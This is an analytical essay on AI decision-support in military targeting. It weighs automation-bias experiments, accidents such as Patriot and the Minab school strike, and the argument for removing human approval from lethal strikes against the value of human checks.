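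Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten airplanes, shown with some features hidden, belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

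Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. This is plausible, but changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right, so these rates are only indirect evidence of automation bias. People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and better-hidden airplanes, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

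For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the airplane to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9 percent for the public.

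Those percentages include trials in which the AI's advice was correct and this error was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimated error rates were about twice as high, at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Part of the gap may come from differences in skill at recognizing airplanes. The cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

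They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, about the same as the public. I doubt this shows much distrust of machines, because the figure includes everyone who didn't switch after correct advice. Judging by the number of trials, that seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent when they described it as still in training. This would be sensible if such descriptions were reliable, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both. An officer who hears that an algorithm is well tested could be misled in the same way if the testers never tried it in snow.

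*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, came closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa and two colleagues built a replica of a targeting system and tried it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software rather than human intelligence officers, especially if expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap, Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

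The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer recommends. But someone can trust officers more than software and still approve too many bad targets from both. Closing this gap in trust by explaining the software's recommendations helps only if the recommendations are good enough to justify the extra trust. A reader of Schneier's post also wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew they were in a study.

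Software made even less difference in an Australian experiment reported by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. In 2024, 81 trainee officers watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to fire a remote gun at an approaching person. Some clips carried labels like those recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions. The experimenters had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see the person for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

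The trainees' judgment was a bigger problem than the labels. In one series of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle. If the statistical model is an ordinary logit, its estimates for the clearer footage imply that they were right about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle and 29 percent when the person had a camera. That would mean they shot most of the people with cameras, so a human check doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an innocent person.

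None of these experiments had people review hundreds of targets over a long shift. About half the advice in the airplane tests was wrong, but software that an army fields should be right much more often. High accuracy can make people less careful. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An officer who has just seen 500 good recommendations may therefore be worse at catching a bad one than a cadet who has seen ten airplanes.

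### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is an American air defense system that can detect, classify and engage aircraft and missiles with a high degree of automation. In 2003, failures in its automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friend from foe contributed to two accidents that killed three people. One accident involved a British Tornado aircraft, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of it in 2004.

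Horowitz and Kahn, who cite that summary and later work on Patriot, describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and grew worse because established practice favored the automated settings. A crew trained to rely on those settings can make the same mistake as a careless one. Both more alert operators and different procedures would have helped.

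Overriding the machine can also be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Disputed accounts of target approval in Gaza

The Israeli military used two decision-support systems in Gaza, the Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. A comment on Schneier's post quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* saying that Lavender alone identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. The passage adds that a person formally approved or rejected each one, but many operators reportedly took as little as 20 seconds to decide.

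Kahn and colleagues believe the reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's 2024 reporting in The Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. According to the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the Israeli military holds that only a commander can make the final decision to use force and that AI tools don't change this. Like the loop terms, that principle covers who decides but not how much time they have to check a target.

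The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Twenty seconds could be the entire review, or only the final approval after analysts had spent hours on the case. If commanders had already set a confidence threshold, the final approver might only be confirming that a name met it. The important human judgment would then be setting the threshold, and more time on each name would make little difference unless the approver could question the threshold itself.

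A longer review was also feasible. Spending 10 minutes on each of 37,000 targets would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 people working eight hours a day could complete in a month. If approvers did spend only 20 seconds on each target, a staff shortage is a poor explanation.

### Iran and the school in Minab

American commanders have confirmed that they used AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of U.S. Central Command, wrote on March 11 that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He added that AI tools could cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The tools included Maven, which was generating and prioritizing targets, according to a March Washington Post report cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the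 Minab school strike*.

It is much harder to establish whether AI caused any particular death. On February 28, at the start of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. An internal Pentagon investigation counted 123 children killed, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in all. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings when Bloomberg described them in September, so the details come from unnamed officials, relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and other outlets.

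The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database.

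Before the war, the military used Maven to cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to another of the outlet's articles, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The order for an overwhelming assault also left less time to finalize targets. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the Minab site. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it didn't.

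There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence. It later added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies.

If the officials' account is right, staff made an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound. The West Point experiment couldn't test for this kind of automation bias, since participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

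Speed is probably only part of the explanation. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which would leave a single approver at most 86 seconds for each. But the building was a fixed target that staff could have checked weeks before the war, and the warning from 2019 had gone unused for years when nobody was in a hurry. An officer who spent an hour rereading the same database entry would probably have approved the strike too. Ten minutes with a recent satellite image might have prevented it, but the rush made it less likely that anyone would look.

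The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The mission's finding is about whether the strike was legal and doesn't establish how much AI contributed to it.

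### Ways to test and improve the check

The most direct test is to plant false targets among the real ones and count how many the reviewer approves. With 20 planted targets, the careful reviewer in the table would approve about 2, and the reviewer who rejects half would approve about 10. Showing that a reviewer is very reliable takes more planted targets. If a reviewer rejects all 20, their true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If they reject 100 out of 100, that upper limit falls to about 3 percent.

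Planted targets should resemble the mistakes that reviewers most need to catch. A reviewer who always notices an inflatable tank might still approve a strike on a school that old records label as military, so testers should plant outdated records as well as decoys. The tests take up reviewers' time. In a real operation, a planted target could also be sent to a weapon, so exercises are safer for these tests unless the software can reliably block the strike order.

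Staff can record refusal rates with little effort, but the rates are hard to interpret. The careful reviewer refuses about 63 percent of the alerts in the table. If two sensors had already filtered the alerts, as in the earlier example with 81 real vehicles and 4 false ones, the same reviewer would refuse only about 9 percent. A low rate can therefore mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking. A quota for refusals would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting valid targets at random.

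A minimum review time prevents the fastest approvals. With a minimum of five minutes, 1,500 targets a day would keep at least five reviewers busy at all times. Some launchers would escape during the wait, and commanders would need an exception for incoming missiles. Reviewers could also wait out the five minutes without checking the target. Requiring them to consult a second source before approving would help more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which the most effective designs against automation bias encouraged people to verify the machine's output independently.

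A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both had to approve each target, two careful reviewers of this kind would pass about 2 false targets instead of 20, but they would also reject about 4 more real ones, and the review would take up to twice as much labor. If both rely on the same outdated database, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. The second reviewer should preferably start from different evidence and not see the first reviewer's decision. Palantir's new tools could serve as another check, but staff may come to trust them as they reportedly trusted Maven.

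The public accounts of African Lion, Scarlet Dragon, Dynamic Front and Project Convergence cited so far give no refusal rates, minimum review times or results from planted targets. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, which came closest, evaluators judged how many of the software's plans were valid, but the published results don't include how often battle managers caught the invalid ones. Exercise organizers could measure this fairly easily, because software that routes approvals could record how long each person took, which sources they opened and what they refused.

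## The argument for faster strikes and the objections to it

Gen. Anderson told CBS News that he found the idea of AI taking over lethal decisions from people "ghoulish". He also thought it "foolish not to adopt it because our adversaries will". He may have meant military AI in general, but the remarks of officers at African Lion can be put together into an argument for weapons that need no approval:

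1. The side that strikes sooner wins engagements.
2. Exercises show that AI makes forces faster.
3. Once software has sped up everything else, human approval will be the main delay.
4. Opponents will stop requiring approval.
5. Armed forces must therefore be ready to stop requiring it too.

Lt. Col. Leonguerrero said systems already exist that save more time by deciding for themselves when to fire, but he would not say whether anyone had used them in real operations. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators on April 30 that AI would not make lethal decisions on the battlefield, but he did not directly answer whether that would always be true. An officer at the exercise, who asked to remain anonymous, said, "We can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer."

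### Fleeting targets and artillery duels

Speed matters most when the target is about to leave. Suppose rocket launchers stay in one place for m minutes on average, and a crew that hasn't yet left is as likely to drive off in one minute as in any other. Then the chance that a launcher is still there t minutes after a drone spots it is e^(−t/m).

| Minutes from detection to impact | Still there, if the average stay is 15 minutes | Still there, if the average stay is 5 minutes |
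|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 | 51 percent | 14 percent |
| 5 | 72 percent | 37 percent |
| 3 | 82 percent | 55 percent |
| 1 | 94 percent | 82 percent |

Faster strikes help a force catch launchers before they move, but make no difference against a fixed target such as a bridge. If launcher crews stay in place for 15 minutes on average, cutting the strike time from 20 minutes to 10 nearly doubles the number of launchers a force can catch, while cutting it from three minutes to one adds only 12 percentage points. If the crews learn to leave after five minutes on average, a force that needs three minutes catches 55 percent of launchers instead of 82, and has to cut its time to one minute to get back to 82 percent.

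Artillery crews face the same problem as the launcher. Radar can trace a shell back to the gun, so they have to move before the other side fires back. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, reported from Ukraine in 2022 that Russian guns could fire on a position within three to five minutes of a drone finding it. At that speed, a crew that takes ten minutes to pack up is in serious danger.

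This is good evidence that speed wins duels, but much weaker evidence for removing human approval. The Russians were fast because a drone watched the target and quickly passed its position to the guns. As far as outsiders know, officers still gave the orders. Their time was about the same as the three minutes measured in Agadir four years later, although the two measurements may cover different intervals.

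Winning duels is also not enough to win a war. Russia had quick guns but still lost most of the Kharkiv region in September 2022. An account of African Lion in Small Wars Journal describes the war in Ukraine as static and attritional, like the First World War, and fought with precise weapons at short range. If both armies can hit whatever they see within minutes, neither can easily gather troops for an attack, so faster strikes on both sides may prolong the stalemate.

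The U.S. Air Force warns of a related danger inside the headquarters, where staff absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". Its doctrine holds that a target matters only for what it lets the enemy do. The count of 13,000 targets struck in Iran is therefore a poor measure of how close the United States came to its aims. Supporters of faster strikes can fairly reply that an army that keeps losing its artillery can't carry out any strategy.

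### From the exercise to the war

The best evidence that AI makes forces faster comes from the war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. It doesn't give the earlier figure or explain the comparison. Staff had also worked on target lists before the war, so the first day tested how many largely known targets the forces could strike, more than how quickly they could hit launchers that appeared without warning. Still, it shows that at least some of the gain in speed carries over from exercises to war.

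How much of the speed gained in exercises would survive in combat depends partly on the radio links. In a preview of African Lion, the U.S. Army listed "unrestricted airspace and an open electromagnetic spectrum" among Morocco's advantages, and said they allowed realistic experiments. An open spectrum could make an exercise more realistic if organizers used it to jam their own troops, which is difficult in most places because of civilian radio users. The Army's preview doesn't mention jamming. Without jamming, drones and headquarters can communicate far more easily than they could near a Russian jammer, and Air Force doctrine expects opponents to be able to disrupt American communications.

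Another RUSI study, by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), estimated that Ukraine lost about 90 percent of the drones it used between February and July 2022, and that a quadcopter survived about three flights on average. Suppose a staff needs three minutes when everything works, but the drone or its link fails on half of all attempts, and each failure adds ten minutes. There is one failure before a success on average, so the average strike takes 13 minutes, and better targeting software wouldn't shorten the ten minutes added by failures.

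Exercise targets are also easier than those in war. Organizers decide how many vehicles to put out, when they appear and whether any are decoys, and the staff know that something will turn up. The Army also wanted the companies in Morocco to learn at once when their equipment failed in the heat and dust. This helps them improve their products, but soldiers may be slower without the companies' engineers nearby.

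Exercises can also underestimate a tool. Soldiers at African Lion had only days with some of the equipment, and a unit that used it every day for a year would probably be faster. Independent tests under harsh conditions would show which effect is larger.

Few such results are public. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviewed the testing behind 26 system evaluations in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It found the testing adequate in 16 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the shortfalls included unrealistic conditions, too little data, and differences between the version tested and the one troops received.

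The office could judge how well 11 systems performed their missions, and rated four effective. That is 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years, although with so few systems the drop could be due to chance. Common problems included immature software, poor network connections and vulnerability to cyberattacks. Any of these could break a kill chain that had worked in an exercise, as a lost connection did at Yuma. DOT&E adds that the Pentagon needs realistic command networks on its test ranges to close gaps in how it tests long-range kill chains from sensor to weapon.

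None of the chapters on joint and Army programs is about Maven. DOT&E completed two reports for Senate appropriators on the Joint Fires Network, which CSIS describes as a complementary system for managing battles. The Department of War's inspector general examined Maven in *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. The report and its one recommendation, which remains open, are classified, so commanders may have independent evidence that the public lacks.

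The office that could produce more of this evidence has shrunk. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. It had recovered to 45 by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarizes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The office covered only 15 of about 110 programs on a faster purchasing route. Its staff told auditors that the services could use that route to avoid some operational tests (GAO, 2026).

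Staff also said they lacked some of the electronic warfare expertise needed to judge whether a targeting network can withstand jamming. The auditors warned of a higher risk that flawed weapons reach troops, but didn't identify a case where this had happened. Hegseth defended the tradeoff in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Getting a tool a year earlier helps soldiers if it works, but the services still need to test it to find out.

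Exercises would be more informative if the services compared them. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025) found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress in connecting the services' sensors, headquarters and weapons, and that few people knew what others had learned from their experiments. In mid-2026, GAO still listed its recommendation to create a framework as open.

### Delays other than approval

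Removing the approval step saves a lot of time only if the other steps are short. The table shows four invented strikes, timed from the moment the software presents a confirmed target.

| Strike | Approval | Everything else | Time saved by removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor against an incoming missile | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 67 percent |
| Armed drone already circling above | 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 75 percent |
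| Howitzers within range | 60 seconds | 150 seconds | 29 percent |
| Howitzers that first have to drive for 20 minutes | 60 seconds | 1,350 seconds | 4 percent |

For the howitzers within range, the steps other than approval take two and a half minutes: 10 seconds to send the order, a minute to load and aim, and 80 seconds of shell flight. Even instant approval could not make the strike faster than that, which is the limit the speed-up formula predicts. Approval accounts for most of the delay in missile defense, where armies already let weapons fire under supervision, and in strikes by armed drones waiting overhead. As armies buy more of these drones, approval will account for a larger share of the delay overall, so this part of the argument may become more accurate.

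Anderson was concerned about the volume of targets, a problem that more approvers or wider delegation can only partly solve. A force that approves more targets also has to supply more ammunition. Firing six shells at each of the 1,500 daily targets discussed at Dynamic Front would take 9,000 shells a day. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the U.S. Army set a goal of producing 100,000 large artillery shells a month, which would last about 11 days at that rate. Aircraft and missiles would strike many of the targets instead, but missiles and aircraft munitions are scarcer than shells.

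Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the Iran campaign had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. He didn't say that shortages had held up strikes, but if they ever do, faster approval will only use up the remaining munitions sooner.

Small Wars Journal calls energy the next hard constraint on drones and robots, because batteries run down and liquid fuel is heavy to carry to the front. Damage assessment also takes time, since sensors have to return to the target and analysts study the results. The U.S. Air Force expects this assessment to lag behind the rest of the cycle at times. If staff approve strikes faster than analysts can assess them, they will approve new strikes on some targets that are already destroyed and overlook some launchers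 that still work.

Some delays come from classification rules. GAO found that overly strict classification significantly hinders the sharing of command data, and the officials it interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. Relaxing these rules where it is safe would save time without removing a check on the target.

### What is known of Chinese and Russian practice

Anderson's claim that adversaries will adopt the technology is a prediction. In the interviews from African Lion, he also said that they "aren't waiting", but neither CBS News nor Small Wars Journal names a country that had dropped human approval.

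The evidence on Russia is more specific. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U had an onboard computer that let it search for and select targets by itself. The service had wreckage to examine, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to emphasize the threat. Components can show what a drone is able to do, but not how often Russian crews let it choose its own targets or how often it chose correctly.

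China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence comes from writings, equipment and diplomacy. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on Chinese military power describes a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which networks using AI would quickly find weak points in American forces and direct strikes at them. Maven has a similar purpose, and an officer could still approve each strike under the Chinese concept.

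In 2018, China said at the UN talks that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that could not be stopped once activated and could learn beyond what people expected of them. China could therefore support the ban and still build most of the weapons that worry campaigners.

The Chinese Communist Party also keeps close control over its officers, and political commissars share command of units. Leaders who don't fully trust their colonels may be reluctant to let software decide when to fire, or they might prefer a machine because it follows orders exactly. Outsiders can't tell from published writings which consideration will prevail.

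Chinese and Russian planners can make the same argument about the United States. American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that builds Maven's image recognition, planned for the system to send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. That would remove people from preparing the intelligence but not from approving the strike, though this difference might not reassure Chinese planners.

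Even if an opponent removes human approval, doing the same isn't always the best response. An army whose drones attack the first thing resembling a launcher will waste many of them on decoys, and the other side can deploy more decoys. Removing approval makes the most sense where the opponent's attacks are too fast for a person to respond, as in missile defense. "Ready" can also mean having tested a mode that doesn't require approval and keeping it switched off. This is a reasonable precaution if the tests are conducted honestly, but opponents will see them and may speed up their own work.

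### When both sides are fast

Speed on both sides can make a crisis harder to stop. Suppose two countries' forces face each other across a border and one fires by mistake. If each side takes three hours to answer an attack, ten replies take 30 hours, which gives leaders time to telephone each other and investigate. At three minutes per reply, the same ten take half an hour, and the leaders may still be waiting for their first briefing.

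In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. His case shows the value of a person who has knowledge the system doesn't use, but it involved nuclear war, where the reasons for caution are much stronger than in an artillery duel.

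For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame of a conventional conflict in which the United States, China and several of their neighbors had many autonomous systems. They found that the speed of these systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. One game with invented forces can show how such escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

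Another argument for speed is that a country that knows it can hit back within minutes has less reason to fire first, and can wait to find out whether an attack was an accident. This holds only if its forces would survive the first strike. If they wouldn't, every minute an opponent cuts from its kill chain makes waiting more dangerous and gives the country more reason to shoot early.

Governments can agree to keep some decisions slow. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A similar promise about ordinary drones would be much harder to verify, because a software update could remove the human approval step without any outwardly visible change.

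### Soldiers' lives

Lt. Gasparri argued that his brigade had to be faster than its adversary, then told CBS News, "It's about saving lives." Speed and saving lives are separate reasons. A robot that clears the wire in a soldier's place protects that soldier whether it works quickly or slowly, and whether or not a person controls its gun. The lives it saves are therefore a reason to buy robots, but not a reason to let the gun fire without approval.

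Robots can give their operators more time to decide whether to shoot. A soldier who sees a figure with what might be a rifle may have only a second, because waiting could be fatal. An operator watching the same figure through a robot's camera risks only the robot, and can wait for a better view. An army gets this benefit only if its commanders are willing to lose some robots.

Faster strikes save soldiers' lives more directly when the enemy is already shooting at them. If a battery fires on a platoon every two minutes, stopping it ten minutes sooner spares the platoon five salvos. The Air Force therefore lets a commander accept more risk and attack at once if a target poses a grave enough threat. A launcher that is firing meets that standard, but one parked beside a road may not.

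But the Air Force also warns in the same doctrine that haste can endanger its own side. Aircraft entering defended areas normally fly with others that jam radars and suppress air defenses, and a hurried strike may have to go without that support. Staff also have less time to choose fuse settings or the direction of attack, so the strike is more likely to fail or to hurt friendly troops. These risks add to the danger to civilians, and removing the approver would not reduce them.

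### Spending the saved time on checks

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, CSIS reports. His numbers are surely rough, but taken literally, they mean that an hour's work included 1.8 minutes of analysis. If software halved the time for gathering data, it would free about 29 minutes. Analysts could use a tenth of that for 4.7 minutes of analysis in total and still finish the task in 34 minutes instead of 60.

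CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigor or judgment. Cukor's figures suggest how this could work, provided commanders leave analysts their share of the time.

A check also gives moving targets more time to escape. Suppose new software cuts a strike from 20 minutes to three, and the commander adds a five-minute check. If launchers stay in place for 15 minutes on average, the old strike would arrive in time for 26 percent of them. The new one would arrive in time for 82 percent without the check and 59 percent with it.

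Suppose also that a hurried reviewer rejects half of the false alerts, that a reviewer with the extra five minutes rejects 90 percent of them, and that both keep 95 percent of the real ones. The results for the 90 real and 198 false alerts in the earlier example are as follows.

| | Launchers still there when the strike arrives | False targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes, hurried review | About 70 | 99 |
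| Eight minutes, careful review | About 50 | About 20 |

The check lets about 20 more launchers escape and keeps about 79 false targets off the approved list. If the false targets are inflatable decoys, the check saves ammunition. If they are civilian trucks, it could save many drivers' lives, and skipping it would be hard to justify unless the escaping launchers were likely to kill more people.

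If crews stay for only five minutes on average, the same check would cut the number of launchers caught from about 47 to 17. A commander might shorten the check, or start it while the gun crew is loading. Five more minutes would make almost no difference to a strike on a depot, bridge or building that has stood in the same place for years.
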